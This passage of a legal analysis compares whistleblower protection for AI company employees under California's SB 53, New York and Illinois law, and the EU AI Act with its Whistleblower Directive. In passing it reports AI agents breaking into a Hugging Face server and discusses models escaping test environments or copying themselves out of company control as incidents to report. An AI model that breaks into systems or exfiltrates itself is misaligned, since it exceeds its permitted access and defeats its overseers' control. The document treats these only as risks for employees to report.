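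An employee who reports a break-in can still rely on computer-crime law. SB 53 may be more useful to an employee who reports a problem earlier. If her company's framework promises to isolate models during dangerous tests, she can report an internet-connected test environment before anything escapes.

### Models below the computing threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models included some of the most advanced then available. The legislators who wrote SB 53 had used computing power as a proxy for a model's capability, but better training methods have made it less reliable.

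The framework, the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk all concern "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. A company could therefore leave a bad result out of a voluntary safety report on a model below the threshold without breaking these rules. An employee who noticed would have to rely on consumer or securities law.

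The protection for reports of danger is broader. Section 1107 of the Labor Code refers to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. A company becomes one when it begins training a single model above the threshold. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded it. If so, SB 53 protects a covered employee at Anthropic who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model, even though it does not require a transparency report for that model. Neither part of SB 53 would protect an employee at a company that has never started a training run that large.

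It can be hard to tell whether a company meets the law's thresholds. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. SpaceX's purchase of xAI the following month probably made xAI large as well, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The computing total for each model must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model built by further training an older one could exceed 10^26 operations even if the latest round of training did not.

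Few employees know these totals. The reasonable-belief test should help an employee who wrongly thinks her company's model is large enough, much as it helped the forklift driver Manuel Contreras. But the mistake becomes harder to defend once a company has publicly said that most of its models are below the threshold, so an announcement meant to inform outsiders about the pace of AI progress could weaken some employees' claims.

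Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but some of them could be harmless. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the dangers of covering too few models and too many. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only legislators can adopt them. Legislators could also reduce the problem for whistleblowers, without changing the threshold for safety reports, by extending section 1107.1 to anyone who develops a foundation model.

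### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety committees denying misconduct.

Their accounts differ. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked on making sure AI systems could still be monitored. The letter said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had checked with his managers throughout.

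Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked to have it removed, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) collects these statements and the company's replies.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied that the company had dismissed them for raising concerns. OpenAI did not tell reporters which policies the researchers had broken. News coverage through October 11 mentioned no lawsuit or retaliation complaint by any of the three, and no outside body had tested either account.

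Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), was more cautious. He said California law protects reports to the government or inside the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one.

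He seems right about the existing law, since neither section lists METR as a recipient of protected reports. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators such as METR if an AI company cuts off their access because of what they report.

The researchers' best legal argument would therefore concern what they told people inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety and could plausibly claim to be covered employees. If one of them told a supervisor about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the company's framework, and that report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. OpenAI could meet that burden by showing that the person had broken a clear rule on confidential information. A general plea to keep AI systems easy to monitor might not have been a protected report, because it does not necessarily identify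 a violation or a specific danger.

Legislators have good reason not to protect every disclosure to an outside group, since anyone can call an organization an AI safety group and OpenAI's model designs would be valuable to competitors. That reason is weaker when the company invited the evaluator to investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access, which critics thought was too little. An evaluator with six days depends on employees to point out what it has missed. Legislators could protect employees who answer an invited evaluator's questions within the scope of its investigation, without protecting people who send secrets to anyone they choose.

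In the meantime, an employee with similar information would be safer taking it to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI that same week as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ more in how they treat whistleblowers.

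New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally differed markedly from California's law. A March 2026 amendment brought it close to that law, though IAPP's *The new frontier* notes that key differences remain. For whistleblowers, the most important New York law is still section 740 of the Labor Law. Unlike section 1107.1, it protects people in any job who report a danger, and it does not require 50 deaths or a single incident. It also covers contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

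New York protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law, but California does not. The RAISE Act will add legal duties, and she will also be protected if she reports a breach of them. New York therefore protects a wider group of AI company employees, although more of the companies are in California.

Illinois's law, SB 315, is the first to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislators had included an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after the industry lobbied heavily. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework, so they cannot make a weak framework stronger. But if a company skips the audit, its employees will have a simple violation to report.

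SB 315 also strengthens companies' duties to handle internal whistleblower reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns. Illinois employees can also use the state's general whistleblower act, which covers reports of danger.

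These laws may also matter to employees in California. Section 1102.5(b) covers violations of a "state" statute without expressly limiting the term to California's. An employee in San Francisco who learned that her company had misled its Illinois auditors could argue that she was reporting a violation of state law. A court might disagree, so she would be safer also identifying a breach of SB 53 in the same facts. A company that lies to an auditor about following its framework has probably misled the public about it too.

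The three laws share most of their definitions, so a weakness in one tends to appear in the others. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If California's Department of Technology recommends a better way to define a frontier model, New York and Illinois will have a reason to adopt it.

### Whether Congress will override the state laws

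President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months later states were increasingly doing so, while Congress had stalled. A president's warning cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that does.

Congress had passed no such act by early December 2026. The Senate's proposed duty of care would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, but the talks stalled in September. When Senator Cantwell published her plan for federal standards and audits, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal framework must replace state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early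 January will lapse. After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) observed that many members of the new Congress want stricter rules but could face a presidential veto.

The effect of an override on whistleblowers depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. OpenAI proposed in June that a federal law adopt recent and pending state laws as the national standard, a plan Khan (2026) examines in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under such a law, an employee in California would lose little protection when reporting a breach, because section 1102.5(b) covers federal statutes as well as state ones. A promise in a company's safety framework would be just as binding if federal law imposed the duty to keep it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety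 frameworks, which makes such a law more plausible.

If Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, an employee who reports a skipped test or an omitted result would have only the protection she had in 2025. Section 1102.5(b) would still be in force, but the new duties whose violations she could report under it would be gone.

Whether section 1107.1 survived would depend on how Congress worded the override. A law that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI might leave the section alone, because the section regulates how companies treat employees. But a company could argue that a rule about catastrophic risks from AI models is an AI regulation, whichever code contains it. Congress could prevent that dispute with a sentence like the one it added to the nuclear statute in 1992, which preserved employees' other rights under federal and state law.

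## How far the EU AI Act closes the gap

The European Union protects AI whistleblowers through a general law for people who report breaches of EU rules in many fields. Since August 2, 2026, that law has covered breaches of the EU AI Act. The protection is legality-based, so it depends on what the AI Act requires. The Act requires more than SB 53 in one respect, because companies must reduce the largest risks from their most capable models whatever they promise in their own safety frameworks.

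### A directive that protects reports about listed laws

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required member states to write its minimum protections into national law by December 2021. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, transport safety, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and network security. For most of these areas, an annex names the specific laws covered.

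An employee can therefore report a clear breach of EU law and still fall outside the Directive. The EU has many rules on health and safety at work, but that area is not on the Directive's list. A builder who reports missing scaffolding rails has to rely on whatever extra protection national law provides.

Within the listed areas, the Directive defines a breach broadly enough to include lawful conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule. The California Supreme Court needed a long argument to reach a similar result for Richard Green, whose employer might not have broken the FAA's regulations. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

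Employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They do not have to prove a breach.

Employees can report inside the company or go straight to a national authority or an EU body. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Employees who go public are protected only in some cases, such as when an authority has already received the report and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or when the employee reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The danger affects only whom the employee may tell, because even a public disclosure must concern a breach.

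The Directive protects many more people than section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, including contractors, suppliers' staff, self-employed people, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former workers and colleagues who help with a report. An outside researcher who tests a model without pay would have a good argument for protection under the Directive, but might not be covered by the AI Whistleblower Protection Act pending in Congress.

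Under the Directive, if an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds. The Directive sets no time limit on this presumption, while California's lasts 90 days. Employees cannot sign these rights away, and they are not liable for revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed that doing so was necessary to reveal a breach.

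### When reports about AI Act breaches became protected

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup of legislators' July 2026 revisions, shows no change to the article.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, a year before this protection did. During that year, an employee who reported a clear breach had no automatic protection. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law. That argument could still matter to someone dismissed in early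 2026. But the Directive's annex identifies product-safety laws by name or by reference to another list, so a court might not accept a law that appears in neither place.

A national whistleblower law that covers every breach of law needs no amendment, but one that copied the Directive's list may need to add the AI Act. Koivula and Koch reported in a guide from about July 2025 that member states had not yet made this change.

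Germany's whistleblower act relies partly on a list, and an early draft of the country's AI bill amended that act to carry out Article 87. The version the government sent to parliament in March 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), still adapted several existing laws to the AI Act, presumably including the whistleblower act. The final act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), appeared on July 28, nearly a year after the EU's deadline for national AI legislation and five days before the protection began.

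In a country that has not updated its list, an employee could argue that Article 87 needs no national law because EU regulations apply directly. The employer could reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that directives require governments to pass laws but do not themselves bind private companies. The employee's argument fits the purpose of Article 87 better, but the first employee to rely on it would be taking a risk.

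Some countries go further than the Directive and offer danger-based protection. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, and French law covers reports of threats to the general interest. Several American AI companies run their European business from Dublin, and the French developer Mistral is based in Paris. An evaluator in either city may be able to report a dangerous model without showing that its release broke the AI Act.

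### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

Article 53 applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation that covers how they tested the model and what they found. On request, they must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

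Article 55 adds four duties for models that pose a systemic risk. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
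- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is therefore presumed to fall under Article 55, although SB 53's duties on frontier models do not apply to it. The Commission can also designate smaller models that are just as capable.

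The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company therefore risks a much larger fine in Europe than under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation.

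### Whether the duty to mitigate systemic risk is a general duty

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk works much like a general-duty clause, because a company can break it by neglecting a hazard that no detailed rule mentions. Unlike the American workplace clause, it protects the public. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 has no 50-death threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so harm that builds up gradually across millions of users could count.

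The duty is narrower than an ordinary general duty because it covers only large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. If a chatbot gave one patient fatal advice, an employee would have to show that the same fault could harm people on a much larger scale.

Article 55 also does not define how much mitigation is enough, so on a literal reading even a weak filter could satisfy it. Gitau and colleagues made a similar complaint about the federal whistleblower bill. The better reading is that the precautions must be adequate to the risk, since otherwise the duty would achieve almost nothing. An employee needs only reasonable grounds to think that the precautions are inadequate, which are easier to establish for an evaluator who has measured the danger.

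The duty is least certain before a model's release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether employees can report risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks.

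### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, and the trade publication PPC Land notes that Meta refused. But until official standards replace the code, a company that does not follow it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

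Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to writing and following a risk-management framework. In particular, they must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They agree to release a model only if they have judged its remaining risks acceptable, to send the AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test it.

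Like the rules in SB 53, these are management-based and let companies define acceptable risk. Unlike SB 53, however, Article 55 applies regardless of what a company writes in its framework. Suppose a framework allows a company to release, without working safeguards, a model that can help build a biological weapon. An employee in California cannot use SB 53 to report that the framework is too weak, but an employee in Europe can report that the company has not mitigated the risk, and the company cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed its framework.

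The code is voluntary, so breaking it does not automatically break the AI Act. But a company that has signed the code is relying on it to prove compliance with the Act. If the company ignores one of the code's commitments, an employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the corresponding duty in the Act. She can point to a missing evaluation without having to persuade anyone of what "mitigate" means.

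The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. That wording covers dangers as well as breaches. But it is an example of good practice in a voluntary document, so a dismissed employee probably could not sue over it.

### The four test concerns under the AI Act

The table applies the Act to the same four concerns used for American law and SB 53. The assumptions are that the employee works in the EU and told her manager about the concern after August 2, 2026, and that the model took more than 10^25 operations to train and reached the EU market after August 2, 2025.

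| Concern | Most useful duty | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Dangerous release | Mitigate systemic risk | Its precautions were adequate |
| B. Skipped tests | Evaluate the model | The tests it did run were enough |
| C. Omitted result | Document evaluation results | The documentation contains the result, even if the public report does not |
| D. Break-in | Mitigate systemic risk and report serious incidents | The break-in happened in testing before release, or the harm was not serious |

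Under the EU AI Act, the employee who reports the dangerous release has an anchor rule that she lacked in older American law. Releasing a model that gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon, when a simple attack gets around its safeguards, looks like a failure to mitigate a systemic risk. She does not have to work in safety or estimate the number of deaths, so an engineer on another team who saw the results could also report them. If she reports before the release, she would need to show that the breach was very likely. A firm launch date and a decision to leave the safeguards unchanged would help show this.

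When a company skips tests, its promises matter less under the Act than under SB 53. The Act itself requires evaluation, so a company that runs no biological tests on a highly capable model is probably in breach even if it never planned to run any. The employee's position is weaker if the company skipped one planned test but ran several others. She would then have to argue that the remaining tests fell below the state of the art, which takes expertise that many of her colleagues lack.

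SB 53 is the better law for reporting the omitted result, because it regulates what large developers tell the public. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a company to record evaluation results for regulators, not to publish them, so a company that documents the bad result but leaves it out of its public report may have complied. The employee could still report the public version as misleading under consumer law, which the Directive also covers. If the company also left the result out of the documentation, she would have a straightforward breach of Article 53 to report.

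The break-in is harder to fit under the Act, which defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that read a few files on a stranger's server may not have caused any of these. The definition also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a break-in that exposed personal data might qualify. The Act's cybersecurity duty does not help much, because it requires the company to protect its own model rather than protect other people from it.

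The Code of Practice fills part of this gap by setting deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. If a signatory doesn't report such a breach in time, an employee can report the missed deadline.

Her warning that a test environment is connected to the internet could also count as a report that the company has not mitigated the risk of losing control, while Section 1102.5(b) might not have protected it. But the company would point out that Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. She would have a stronger case if the model were already on sale in Europe.

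### The systems that gained more time

A duty cannot be an anchor rule until it takes effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Rules for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as safety components in machines, start on August 2, 2028. The law firm SZA's *Mandanteninformation KI Omnibus* calls the extra time the amendment's most important change.

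Suppose an engineer finds in December 2026 that her company's hiring software rejects women far more often than equally qualified men, because nobody checked the training data. The AI Act will not require companies to examine such data for bias until December 2027. EU law already forbids sex discrimination in hiring, but the Directive does not list discrimination among the areas it covers. If her country enacted only the Directive's minimum, a complaint about discrimination may not be protected.

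Data-protection law offers her another route. The software processes personal data, and EU law requires companies to process such data fairly and to assess high risks to people's rights in advance. If the company never made that assessment, she can report the omission. She would be reporting a missing assessment when her concern is bias, much as Kathy Sylvester had to present false test times in a drug trial as fraud.

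Employees who work on AI in physical products are better protected in the meantime, because the Directive already covers EU rules on the safety of machines, toys and medical devices. An engineer who knows that an AI component makes a machine move unpredictably can report a breach of product-safety law without waiting for August 2028. Pingen adds that reports on consumer protection and information security may already qualify too.

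The delay will also have a lasting effect, because most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that sells its hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to comply, unless public authorities are meant to use the system. Its employees would have no high-risk duty to cite even after the rules start.

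The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but companies already had until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released in the EU before August 2, 2025. An employee who says that her company never properly evaluated a model from early 2025 may have no breach to report until the 2027 deadline. This gap matters less every month because companies replace their leading models quickly.

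### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers on November 24, 2025. People with a professional connection to the companies it supervises can report in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, to decide within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers, and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

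According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI gave limited advice on the tool's policies and speaks well of the tool, but acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

An employee needs to choose the right form, because the AI Office also runs a complaints tool for individuals and organizations and a separate channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Neither is anonymous, PPC Land reports, and a company accused through the business channel can see the case file as part of its defense. The complaints tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55.

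The whistleblower tool accepts more reports than the law protects. Its instructions, which AIWI quotes, also invite reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who reads this might think she can safely report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Office would consider her report, but the Directive protects her only if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach. The California Labor Commissioner's notice about unsafe work practices could mislead employees in the same way.

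The Commission can act on some dangers even without a proven breach. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards.

The European Commission's official page on its AI Act Whistleblower Tool gives no figures on reports received or investigations opened, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether employees of the leading developers use the tool or whether their reports lead to anything.

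### An employee in California who writes to Brussels

Many of the people who know most about frontier models do not work in the EU. The leading American developers have most of their staff in the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers people whose working relationship falls under EU law, whatever their citizenship. It covers an American employed in Dublin or someone working abroad on an EU employment contract, but not an engineer in San Francisco on an ordinary Californian contract.

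That engineer can still use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI confirms that she gets no European protection from retaliation. Californian law may not protect her either, because section 1102.5(b) does not cover breaches of European law. Somebody who knew that a company had evaded EU tests, as Devin Kim's complaint alleges about xAI, could therefore give the AI Office useful evidence and have no protection under European or Californian law. Californian law may also not cover reports to the AI Office, because legislators probably did not have a European regulator in mind when they protected reports to public agencies, and section 1107.1 does not list foreign authorities.

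She could also be sued over the documents she sends, because the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. The Directive would protect a colleague in Dublin from liability for sending the same file.

AIWI suggests that some American employees may be able to rely on securities law if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. They would need to file a separate report with the SEC.

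Most employees in California would be safer reporting a breach of American law based on the same facts. If a company skips a test that its published framework promised, it may break both SB 53 and Article 55. An engineer at the company can report the SB 53 breach to her manager or the California Attorney General and be protected for that report. She could then also contact the AI Office anonymously. If the company identified her and fired her, it might say it did so because she contacted the AI Office, but it would still have to answer her claim that the California report contributed to the firing.

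This does not work for a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Suppose a company releases such a model in Europe without testing whether it can help make biological weapons, and makes no promises about testing. Article 55 required an evaluation, but SB 53's framework and reporting duties do not apply to a model of that size. An evaluator in the Dublin office can report a breach of EU law, but a colleague in San Francisco who works on the same model and raises the same objection with the same manager may have no breach to report.
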